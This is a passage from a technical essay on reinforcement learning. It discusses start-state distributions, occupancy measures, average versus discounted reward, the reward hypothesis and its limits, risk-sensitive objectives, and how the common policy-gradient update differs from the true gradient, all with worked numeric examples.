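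| Probability of Near | Sees the start state | Can't see it, waits | Can't see it, takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.50 | 1.94 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5.24 | 3.65 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 5.74 | 4.78 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.23 | 5.91 | 4 |

Of the two blind policies, waiting has the higher value from Near and taking has the higher value from Far, so which is better overall depends on μ.

A neural network often constrains an agent in a similar but milder way, because it uses the same parameters in all states. An adjustment that makes waiting more likely in Near may also make it more likely in Far. Suppose a network can make the probability of waiting at most 0.2 higher in Near than in Far. If p is below 0.563, its best policy waits with probability 0.2 in Near and never waits in Far. If p is above 0.563, its best policy always waits in Near and waits with probability 0.8 in Far. The threshold is the same as for the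 blind agent, and crossing it changes the behaviour in both states. For a language model, μ is the mix of prompts.

### Training from other start states

A designer may want to train an agent from start states that differ from the ones it will meet in use. Kakade and Langford (2002) show why in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, using an example with n states in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that starts at the left end and picks actions at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal. With 50 states, that is more than 10¹⁵ steps, and until the agent reaches the goal it has no evidence that moving right is better.

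If some training episodes start close to the goal, the agent finds it quickly and can then learn about states further away. Kakade and Langford therefore propose a restart distribution, which spreads the training starts more evenly over the states. A policy that is optimal from every state is best under both the restart distribution and the original one. But they warn that within a restricted class of policies, the best one under the restart distribution may do badly under the original.

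If 70% of the blind agent's training episodes start in Near, it learns to wait, with J = 4.78 in training. If Near and Far are equally likely when the agent is used, the same policy has J = 3.65, and the agent would have done better to take the reward of 4. An agent that could see the start state would lose nothing by training on the 70% mix.

### The occupancy measure

J can also be written as a sum over steps instead of a sum over start states. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the discounted expected number of times that the agent is in state s and picks action a:

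ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so J is the sum over t of γᵗ times the expected reward for step t. That expected reward is the sum of Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, where r(s, a) is the short form of the reward function, already averaged over next states. Adding up over time first and over states and actions second gives

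J = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a).

For the policy that waits half the time, with equally likely starts, ρ(Near, take) and ρ(Far, take) are both 0.25. The agent waits in Near with probability 0.25 and reaches Near-2 two steps later, so ρ(Near-2, wait) = 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025. The value for Far-2 is the same. All other expected rewards are zero, so J = 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.2025 × 8 + 0.2025 × 1, which is again about 3.82.

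Many authors multiply ρ by 1 − γ so that it adds up to 1 and becomes a probability distribution. Kakade and Langford scale their values in the same way, which would turn the 6.48 for waiting from Near into 0.648. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) leaves both unscaled. The factor doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes numbers from different papers hard to compare.

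J is linear in ρ because it is a sum of the ρ(s, a), each multiplied by a fixed number. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures, so its J is the average of their J values.

J need not be linear in the policy's probabilities. If the agent had to wait twice in a row to get the prize, and chose to wait with probability w each time, it would get the prize with probability w². Halving w would then cut the prize's contribution to J to a quarter of its previous value. The occupancy measure ρ already includes this multiplication, since its value for the last step contains the factor w².

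Linearity turns the search for the best policy into a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The constraints say that an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from another one:

Σ ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ ρ(s, a) p(s′ | s, a) for every state s′,

where the left-hand sum runs over actions and the right-hand sum over states and actions. No ρ(s, a) may be negative. After solving this, one gets the policy back by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for its state.

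It also follows that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same J under every reward function. J depends on the rewards only through their averages. If Near-2 gave a reward of 8 every time instead of 10 or 0, every policy's J would stay the same, although the returns would be much less spread out. A designer who cares about that spread needs another summary of the return.

Kakade and Langford use occupancy to compare two policies. Let V and A be the values and advantages of the old policy π, and let the agent follow a new policy π′. Along any trajectory, add up γᵗ(R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)). Each V after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is G₀ − V(S₀). The average of the bracket, given the state and action, is the old policy's advantage A(s, a). Taking expectations on both sides gives

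J(π′) − J(π) = Σ ρ′(s, a) A(s, a),

where ρ′ is the occupancy measure of the new policy. For example, changing from always taking to waiting at Near has an advantage of 2.48 there. With equally likely starts, J rises by 0.5 × 2.48 = 1.24, from 4 to 5.24.

This formula can also be used to bound the loss from training on the wrong start states. Kakade and Langford prove that the loss can't exceed the product of two quantities. The first is the sum, over all states, of the best available action's advantage, weighted by how often the trained policy visits each state in training. The second is the largest ratio, in any state, of the optimal policy's visits in use to the trained policy's visits in training.

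The blind agent that learned to wait on the 70% mix can improve only by taking at Far, where the advantage of taking is 3.19 and the training occupancy is 0.3. The largest ratio is also at Far, 0.5/0.3. The bound is therefore 0.3 × 3.19 × 0.5/0.3 = 1.595, which happens to equal the actual loss, 5.24 − 3.645. If training had never started in Far, the ratio would be infinite and the bound would not limit the loss.

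### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no episodes. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet packets and managing a warehouse's stock. In such tasks, the agent may never return to its start state, so μ seems a strange choice of weights. A natural alternative is to weight each state by d(s), the long-run fraction of time the policy spends there.

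This makes the discount factor irrelevant to the ranking of policies. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the derivation. Taking expectations in the recursion G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1} gives

V(s) = r_π(s) + γ Σ P_π(s′ | s) V(s′),

where r_π(s) is the policy's expected reward in s, and P_π(s′ | s) is the probability that its next state is s′. Multiply both sides by d(s) and add over all states. The first term on the right becomes the average reward per step, r̄. In the second term, each V(s′) is multiplied by Σ d(s) P_π(s′ | s), which equals d(s′), because one more step doesn't change the long-run fractions. Therefore

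Σ d(s) V(s) = r̄ + γ Σ d(s) V(s), and so Σ d(s) V(s) = r̄ / (1 − γ).

If an agent's start state is drawn from d, its state also has distribution d at every later step. Its expected reward is therefore r̄ at every step, so its expected discounted total is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …).

Suppose the example repeats forever from Near, waiting always succeeds, and every round lasts three steps. An agent that takes the 4 then receives no reward for the next two steps. Taking the 4 gives an average reward of 1.33 per step, and waiting gives 3.33.

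| γ | Policy | Value from Near | Values averaged over its own long-run states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always take | 4.57 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | always wait | 2.86 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | always take | 14.76 | 13.33 |
| 0.9 | always wait | 29.89 | 33.33 |

From Near, the better policy depends on γ and changes at about 0.63. In the last column, waiting is 2.5 times as good as taking for both values of γ because of how the states are weighted. An agent that always takes never reaches Near-2, where the 10 is one step away. The waiting agent spends a third of its time there, so that state's high value gets a weight of one third in its average.

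An ordinary discounted algorithm doesn't maximise the quantity in the last column. Q-learning, for instance, estimates the value of each action in the current state and picks the action with the highest estimate. With γ = 0.5, it would take the 4 at Near every time and earn only 1.33 per step. Naik and colleagues warn against concluding from the derivation that such algorithms maximise average reward whatever γ is.

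Naik and colleagues conclude that discounted reinforcement learning in continuing tasks is not an optimisation problem as researchers usually state it. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest value in every state. When the agent can't represent that policy, as with most neural networks, the remaining policies tend to be like the two blind ones, each better in some states and worse in others. The definition then doesn't identify a best policy. If the designer weights the states by d to get a single score, γ no longer affects how the policies rank. They therefore recommend maximising average reward directly.

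Fixing a start-state distribution μ makes the objective well defined. J = Σ μ(s) V(s) gives each policy one number, so any two policies can be ranked, including those that a limited network can represent. Agarwal and colleagues include μ in the definition of the decision process, and Kakade and Langford also define their goal this way. Naik and colleagues reject this objective because it gives too much importance to the early part of an agent's life. Their title, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", is therefore too strong if it is applied to J, since maximising J is an ordinary optimisation problem.

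The complaint that discounting gives too much weight to early rewards still has merit. With γ = 0.9 and a constant reward, everything after the first 44 steps contributes less than 1% of the return. This weighting makes sense if the system really has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, but it makes little sense for a system that should run well for years.

Raising γ towards 1 reduces the difference between the two objectives. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) points out that (1 − γ)J then approaches the average reward, which doesn't depend on μ. In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, the best policy also stops changing once γ exceeds a critical value, which is about 0.63 in the three-step rounds. Naik and colleagues object that designers can't know this value in advance and that most algorithms become less stable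 as γ approaches 1.

Average reward is independent of the start state only if the agent ends up in the same set of states wherever it begins. If Near and Far each restarted in themselves forever, the long-run average would depend on which one the agent started in, and μ would matter again. Dewanto and Gallagher note that in episodic tasks, the usual end state with zero reward forever makes the average reward zero for every policy. Waiting and taking would then have the same average reward in the original example.

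### Estimating J from a sample of runs

In practice, nobody knows all the probabilities needed to calculate J. The usual estimate is the sample mean, which is the average return over n episodes run with the policy. Knox and colleagues describe this mean as an unbiased estimate of J, which means that over many repetitions of the whole experiment, the estimates would average out to J.

One estimate may still be far off. The standard error measures how far it typically falls from J. Let σ be the standard deviation of the return, the square root of its average squared distance from J. The variance of a sum of n independent returns is nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so

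standard error = σ / √n.

For waiting from Near, the return has variance σ² = 0.8 × (8.1 − 6.48)² + 0.2 × (0 − 6.48)² ≈ 10.5 and standard deviation σ = 3.24. With 100 runs, the standard error of the average return is 0.32. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,050 runs.

Small samples can mislead badly here. With five waits from Near, there is about a 6% chance that at most two succeed, which puts the sample mean below 4 and makes taking look better than waiting. There is a 33% chance that all five succeed, which gives a sample mean of 8.1. That estimate is too high, but the standard error calculated from the sample is 0 because the five returns are identical.

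Varying the start state adds to the spread of returns. The policy that waits at Near and takes at Far has J = 5.24 when both starts are equally likely. Its returns have σ = 2.61, so the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.26. An experimenter who can choose the start states could run exactly 50 episodes from each, which removes the random variation in how many episodes start at Near or Far and lowers the standard error to 0.23.

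The standard error doesn't account for mistakes in the choice of start states. If every test episode began in Near, the sample mean would approach 6.48 instead of 5.24, and more runs would shrink the standard error without correcting this bias.

Published learning curves usually also reflect variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues plot the average return of the ten most recent episodes, then average the curves of 30 independent training runs and show the standard error. Each run produces a different policy, so the standard error measures uncertainty in the training method's average result. Testing one of the 30 policies for thousands more episodes would give a better estimate of that policy's J, but it wouldn't show how good the next policy from the same method would be.

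## Whether an expected sum can state the aim

The expected return J ranks policies, but a designer needs that ranking to match an aim. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that this is always possible, because anything we mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis assumes that one number is enough to cover everything the designer cares about, that adding up the numbers for separate steps gives the worth of a whole trajectory, and that the mean is the right summary of those totals over many trajectories.

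The premises can fail separately. A designer may score every trajectory with one number even though no sum of step rewards reproduces those scores. Another designer may accept the return as the score of each trajectory but object to averaging a disaster with a success.

### What the preferences must be like

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats the question as one about preferences between lotteries. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a lottery gives each history a probability. Running a policy in an environment produces a lottery. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onward, they always prefer the first policy's lottery.

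Four conditions on these preferences come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
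- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, a number for each history, whose expectation ranks the lotteries correctly. Continuity also provides a way to measure it. In the running example, give a failed wait a utility of 0 and a successful one a utility of 1, and ask the designer what chance of success would make waiting exactly as good as taking the 4. If the answer is 0.494, the utility of taking is 0.494. (A designer who agrees with the discounted returns at γ = 0.9 would give this answer, because 4/8.1 is about 0.494.)

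This utility scores whole histories, but it's easy to turn into step rewards. If the reward for each step is the change in utility at that step, the rewards add up to the utility of the history. However, such a reward can depend on everything that happened earlier. With ten possible observation-action pairs at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and the reward rule may need a separate entry for each one.

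The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, allows a reward that depends only on the latest step. Roughly, putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every A and B. Since preferences don't come with numerical strengths, the exact condition uses lotteries. The designer must be indifferent between these two:

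- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Suppose A ends in the prize, B ends in nothing, t is a waiting step and γ(t) is 0.9. The designer must then be indifferent between a 52.6% chance of the prize one step later and a 47.4% chance of the prize now. The waiting step occurs with the same probability in both lotteries, so any reward for it cancels.

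The theorem in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

This is the recursion for the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, γ = 1 everywhere covers total and average reward, and γ = 0 at some step excludes all later rewards, as the end of an episode does.

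The designer therefore can't pick the discount after settling the preferences, because the preferences determine both the reward and the discount. Someone who minds a robot taxi losing time with a passenger aboard, but not at a charging station, needs γ = 1 for the charging step and a lower γ for the passenger step. The condition also rules out a negative γ, because a step may weaken or erase a preference about what comes next but can't reverse it.

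The rewards are fixed except for their scale. Doubling them all doesn't change the agent's preferences, but adding a constant can change them when episodes differ in length. With 2 added to every reward in the running example, taking in Far is worth 6 and waiting there is worth 0.81 + 2 × 2.71 = 6.23, so the agent should now wait. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences.

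The theorem doesn't show that anyone's aims meet the five conditions, and psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices violate the four older ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* replies that stating a goal is different from pursuing it consistently. That is fair, but it means the hypothesis covers only goals that someone can state consistently.

### Tasks with no suitable reward function

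Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask whether any reward function fits a given task in a known environment. The designer can state the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, and the rankings may leave some pairs unranked. A reward function fits if it puts the policies' values from the start state, or the trajectories' returns, in the required order. For each way of stating a task, they prove that there are tasks that no reward function can fit if it depends only on the latest step.

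One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose each action in exactly one state. For instance, a machine might alternate between a day shift and a night shift, with an agent that either cleans it or runs it in each shift. The designer wants one cleaning every 24 hours, in either shift. D denotes the day rewards and N the night rewards. Starting from the day shift, the four policies have these values, each multiplied by 1/(1 − γ²) because the pattern repeats every two steps.

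| Policy | Acceptable? | Value before multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Clean by day only | yes | D_clean + γN_run |
| Clean by night only | yes | D_run + γN_clean |
| Clean in both shifts | no | D_clean + γN_clean |
| Never clean | no | D_run + γN_run |

For any choice of the four rewards, the values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher, so no choice of rewards can rank the policies correctly. The fifth condition also fails. Cleaning the machine at night is better than running it if it ran all day, but worse if the agent cleaned it during the day, so at least one of the day steps reverses a preference about the night.

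A designer who would settle for cleaning by day only can get it by giving a reward of 1 for cleaning by day and for running at night. The difficulty comes from requiring both schedules to be equally acceptable, or at least to beat the alternatives. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can separate them, but this is less troubling because they produce identical histories, and the framework of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats them as equally good.

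To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks aren't random sets of policies, so a designer can't use these shares to estimate how often a real task will lack a suitable reward function.

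Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to check whether a task has a suitable reward function. Because J is linear in the rewards, the task's requirements on the reward function form a linear programme, and solving it either produces a suitable function or shows that none exists. The designer has to know the environment, though. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

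The usual reply is to enlarge the state. If the state records what the agent did in the previous shift, a reward of 1 for doing something different makes both cleaning schedules optimal. The same method works for another of the paper's tasks, always moving in the same direction on a grid. The grid position alone doesn't show which direction the agent chose earlier, so the state has to include that direction too.

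Adding the last k actions to the state, with m choices each time, can multiply the number of states by mᵏ, and the agent then needs experience of the new states or some way to generalise between them. Enlarging the state also weakens the hypothesis. If the designer may put the whole history into the state, the four older conditions are enough to guarantee that step rewards exist, but the claim that step rewards add up is then little help in working out which rewards an agent could learn from.

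### One number or several

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton go further than the reward hypothesis and propose that intelligence itself can arise from maximising reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to the assumption that this reward is a single number. They quote Silver and colleagues' view that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that methods for several objectives solve special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because a method that can handle any number of rewards can also handle one.

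A weighted sum can't represent every preference a designer might have. Suppose a policy's return has two parts, x and y, and the available results are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weight w on x and 1 − w on y, the three results score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no choice of w selects (4, 4). A designer who wants the lower part to be as high as possible has the utility min(x, y), the smaller of the two numbers, which gives (4, 4) a score of 4 and the others 0.

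But a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the state includes the running totals of x and y, the reward can be the change in min(x, y) at each step, and the returns are then 0, 0 and 4, as the designer wants. If each total can take any whole value from 0 to 100, including the totals multiplies the number of states by up to 10,201.

Single-number rewards fail more seriously when the designer wants to average outcomes before scoring them. Suppose one policy gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance, and another always gives (4, 4).

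| Policy | Average first, then take the minimum | Take the minimum first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10), equal chance | min(5, 5) = 5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Changing the order of scoring and averaging reverses the ranking, and the right order depends on the purpose. If x and y are the food and water for one expedition, every trip needs enough of both, so scoring should come first. If they are deliveries to two villages that each need a certain amount over a year, averaging should come first, because alternating between (10, 0) and (0, 10) serves both villages better than delivering (4, 4) every time.

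Scoring each outcome and then averaging the scores gives an ordinary expected utility. Averaging x and y before scoring them does not, because the coin toss then scores 5 although each of its outcomes scores 0. No expected return can reproduce this, because the expected return J of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their J values. Enlarging the state doesn't help. The designer can instead redefine the episode as a whole year, so that x and y are annual totals and scoring before averaging gives nearly the desired answer. The agent then has to learn from one score a year, or from rewards that depend on the year's running totals.

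A limit on an average causes the same problem. Suppose a fast delivery earns 10 and uses 2 units of fuel, a slow one earns 4 and uses none, and the fleet may use at most 1 unit per trip on average. Always driving fast breaks the limit, so the designer prefers always driving slowly. An equal mixture of the two uses 1 unit on average and earns 7, so the designer prefers it to either one alone, which violates independence. Subtracting a fuel penalty from the reward doesn't fix this. If the penalty is below 3 per unit, always driving fast is best, and if it is above 3, always driving slowly is best. At 3, every mixture ties, including those that break the limit.

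*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a similar example to show that constrained objectives can violate independence and continuity. The paper does not count objectives that do so as goals in the hypothesis's sense. But a fleet's aim can still be reasonable when it includes a fuel quota, so the result is better read as a limit on what rewards can express.

Some designers want safety to come before everything else, so that no profit can justify any extra chance of an accident. Suppose the penalty for an accident is 1,000,000. A policy that earns 10 more but adds a one-in-a-million chance of an accident loses only 1 on average from the penalty, so the agent accepts the risk. A larger penalty reduces the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero.

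This aim violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that it needs two numbers, compared in order, so that the second matters only when the first is tied. The result builds on Melvin Hausner's 1950s theorem that preferences meeting the other three conditions always have a utility made of one or more numbers compared in this way. Unlike optimal policies for constrained problems, optimal policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies.

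When comparing finitely many policies in one known environment, a single number is still enough. The accident probabilities of any two policies are either equal or differ by at least some fixed amount, so a large enough penalty for accidents always puts safety first. If the agent estimates these probabilities from data, a strict priority for safety could make it ignore profit altogether and choose policies based on meaningless differences in estimated risk, because estimates are almost never exactly equal. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that avoids the need for exact ties by allowing some slack in each objective.

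Completeness faces a different objection. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some people think values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, and ask how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency. A slightly better breakfast should win over someone who was indifferent between the two, but it need not if the two are incomparable. An agent still has to choose, so a reward function imposes a comparison that its designer may never have made.

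Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal could combine an animal's separate drives, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. This doesn't follow, because a reward can depend on the state of the body. Singh and colleagues' simulated creature, for instance, learned to balance hunger and thirst from a single reward signal.

### When the mean is a poor summary

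Suppose a gambler stakes all their wealth in every round of a bet that multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The mean multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over many rounds, wins and losses come in roughly equal numbers, so the typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

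After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, but only 14% of players are ahead. More than half of that mean comes from runs with at least 71 wins, which about one player in 62,000 achieves. A sample of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss them and give an estimate far below the true mean.

If the reward is the change in wealth and there is no discounting, the return is final wealth minus starting wealth, and an agent that maximises J stakes everything. If the reward is instead the change in the logarithm of wealth, the return is the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth. When the agent stakes everything, a win gives ln 1.5 = 0.405 and a loss gives ln 0.6 = −0.511. The mean is −0.053 a round, so the agent prefers not playing to staking everything.

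If the agent can choose what share of its wealth to stake each round, staking one quarter maximizes the average logarithmic reward. A win then multiplies its wealth by 1.125, and a loss multiplies it by 0.9.

| Share staked | Mean wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 3.46 | 1.86 |
| All | 131.5 | 0.005 |

Changing the reward from wealth to its logarithm therefore changes the aim, and with it the best policy. The agent still maximizes an expected sum of step rewards, so the bet is an objection to using money as the reward, but not to the reward hypothesis.

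The logarithm isn't always the right choice either. If a thousand players pooled their wealth after every round and divided it equally, wins and losses would nearly average out within each round, and everyone's wealth would grow by almost 5% a round. A designer who runs many such bets side by side therefore has good reason to use money as the reward, unlike a gambler with one fortune that carries over from round to round.

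### Risk and the distribution of returns

Other objectives depend on more than the mean of the returns. One subtracts a penalty for variance, and another averages only the worst returns. When the agent waits from Near at γ = 0.9, the worst fifth of returns average 0, less than the 4 from taking, but the worst half average 4.86, which is more. The designer therefore has to decide how cautious the agent should be, by choosing what fraction of returns to average, before the agent can choose between waiting and taking.

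To optimise such an objective, an agent may need to remember what it has already received. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Always choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the objective subtracts more than 2 for each unit of variance, choosing the opposite is better, but an agent whose state doesn't include the first reward can't do this.

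*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* traces this failure to the fifth condition and proposes enlarging the state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the exclusion of risk-sensitive aims to independence, and cites a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a common version, many people prefer a sure million to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Independence rules out this combination because the second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of a million, common to both options, with an 89% chance of nothing.

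Both explanations are right, but for different aims. A designer who scores each return with a curved utility, such as its square root, can be averse to risk and still satisfy independence, and step rewards can express this aim once the state includes the running total. A variance penalty violates independence. With a penalty of 1 per unit of variance, the agent prefers a sure 10 to a sure 9. But if it has a half chance of getting the prize and otherwise gets nothing, it prefers the prize of 9, which scores 4.5 − 20.25 = −15.75, to the prize of 10, which scores 5 − 25 = −20.

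Enlarging the state cannot make an expected return reproduce that ranking, but it can sometimes recover the best policy. In the example with two rewards, a bonus for reaching a total of exactly 1 is enough. The preference for the smaller prize is also a reason to distrust variance penalties as statements of an aim, regardless of what rewards can express.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, so an agent can use summaries other than the mean. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that extends this approach to goals such as keeping a return within a given range. That method also adds a running account of past rewards to the state.

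### Agents that never start again

Averaging over trajectories assumes that the agent could start again many times. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent learning throughout its life in the real world can never return to an earlier situation. Bowling also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. He and Elelimy keep that paper's five conditions and its reward functions for stating goals, but they reject the expected sum as the way to evaluate the agent.

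Their replacement, hindsight rationality, treats every moment of the agent's life as the start of a new world. At each moment, it compares the agent's expected discounted return from then on if it continues as it is with its return if it changes its policy in some fixed way. The agent's regret for not making a change is the average amount by which the change would have increased this return. An agent is hindsight rational if its regret for every change on a chosen list shrinks to zero or below.

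Suppose the running example repeats forever, 60% of rounds start in Near, and we count only the current round's return. An agent that always takes has a regret per round of 0.6 × 2.48 − 0.4 × 3.19 ≈ 0.21 compared with always waiting, and 0.6 × 2.48 ≈ 1.49 compared with waiting only in Near. An agent's regret therefore depends on which alternatives we compare it with.

Bowling and Elelimy concede that regret doesn't fully rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. An agent that blunders early into a place where every action is equally bad has no regret from then on, although another agent might have avoided it. They accept that benchmarks may still need the expected discounted return to compare agents. Hindsight rationality is better suited to checking whether an agent is adapting well to the situation it is in.

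The five conditions also describe one fixed set of preferences. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem under these conditions but contrasts goals of this kind with open-ended evolution. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on systems that keep learning while in use, lists changing goals among the reasons they need to adapt. New regulations or a change in the designer's priorities can alter the reward function even if the environment stays the same.

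Vamplew and colleagues argue that keeping several rewards separate has a practical advantage, even if a single number could express the aim at any one time. Suppose an agent has learned that three policies bring (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the designer changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.2 and 0.8. The agent can calculate the new scores of 2, 8 and 4 without further learning. If it had stored only the old weighted scores of 5, 5 and 4, it couldn't tell the first two policies apart and would have to learn their values again.

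## What an algorithm maximises and what a paper reports

Even when a designer is content to maximise the expected return J, the training program may do something slightly different. Researchers can state J as their objective, train with an update that isn't the gradient of J, and report a third quantity as the result. They may call all three "reward" in papers and training logs.

In the running example, suppose the stated objective is J with γ = 0.6. Waiting from Near is worth 0.36 × 8 = 2.88, so taking the 4 is optimal, and the agent learns to do so. If the paper reports undiscounted totals, this agent scores 4 from Near, although waiting would have scored 8 on average. This mismatch between the objective and the reported score is common because, as Zhang and colleagues note, practitioners usually judge policies by the undiscounted return.

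Loose wording makes the difference harder to notice. The phrase "expected episodic reward" sometimes means a discounted expected return, although it doesn't mention discounting. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses "expected discounted trajectory reward", which mentions the discounting but still uses "reward" for a total.

### The policy gradient and its factor γᵗ

Many algorithms improve a policy by making small changes to its parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇J is the list of slopes of J, one for each parameter, and a policy gradient method repeatedly moves θ a short way in the direction of ∇J.

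J is the sum over trajectories of each one's probability times its return. A trajectory's probability is a product, and θ affects only the factors that come from the policy. The slope of a probability P equals P times the slope of ln P, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

∇J = E[G₀ Σ ∇ ln π(A_t | S_t)], with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

The action at time t can't change the rewards that came before it, so those rewards cancel out on average. The rewards from time t onward remain. Their discounted total is G_t if we count the delay from time t, but J counts it from the start of the episode, which multiplies the total by γᵗ. Therefore

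∇J = E[Σ γᵗ G_t ∇ ln π(A_t | S_t)].

The common implementation leaves out the γᵗ and follows E[Σ G_t ∇ ln π(A_t | S_t)], though it still discounts inside G_t. This makes no difference in the running example, because the agent's only choice comes at t = 0 and γ⁰ = 1, but it makes a large difference in a long episode. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007 in the true gradient and 1 in the common version. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) says that people have often mistaken the common version for the gradient of the discounted objective.

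### An update with no objective behind it

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the common update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. In the paper's example, an agent makes two decisions in a row and gets a reward of 1 at the second step if both are correct. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly, each with its own parameter. The discounted J is γp₁p₂ and the undiscounted J is p₁p₂.

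| Direction | Slope for p₁ | Slope for p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of discounted J | γp₂ | γp₁ |
| Gradient of undiscounted J | p₂ | p₁ |
| Common update | γp₂ | p₁ |

The common update agrees with the discounted gradient on the first decision and with the undiscounted gradient on the second. (The slopes for the parameters themselves contain a further factor, which is the same in every row.)

No third objective fits. If one did, adding up slope times distance along a path would give the rise in that objective, so any two paths between the same points would give the same total. But when γ = 0.9 and both probabilities rise from 0.2 to 0.8, the total depends on which rises first. Raising p₁ first gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.588, while raising p₂ first gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.552.

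This can be harmless. Here all three directions push both probabilities towards 1, which is the best policy. But Nota and Thomas also give an example in which the common update leads to the worst policy. In it, an agent chooses twice between actions a₁ and a₂, and must use the same probability p of choosing a₁ both times.

| Decision | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
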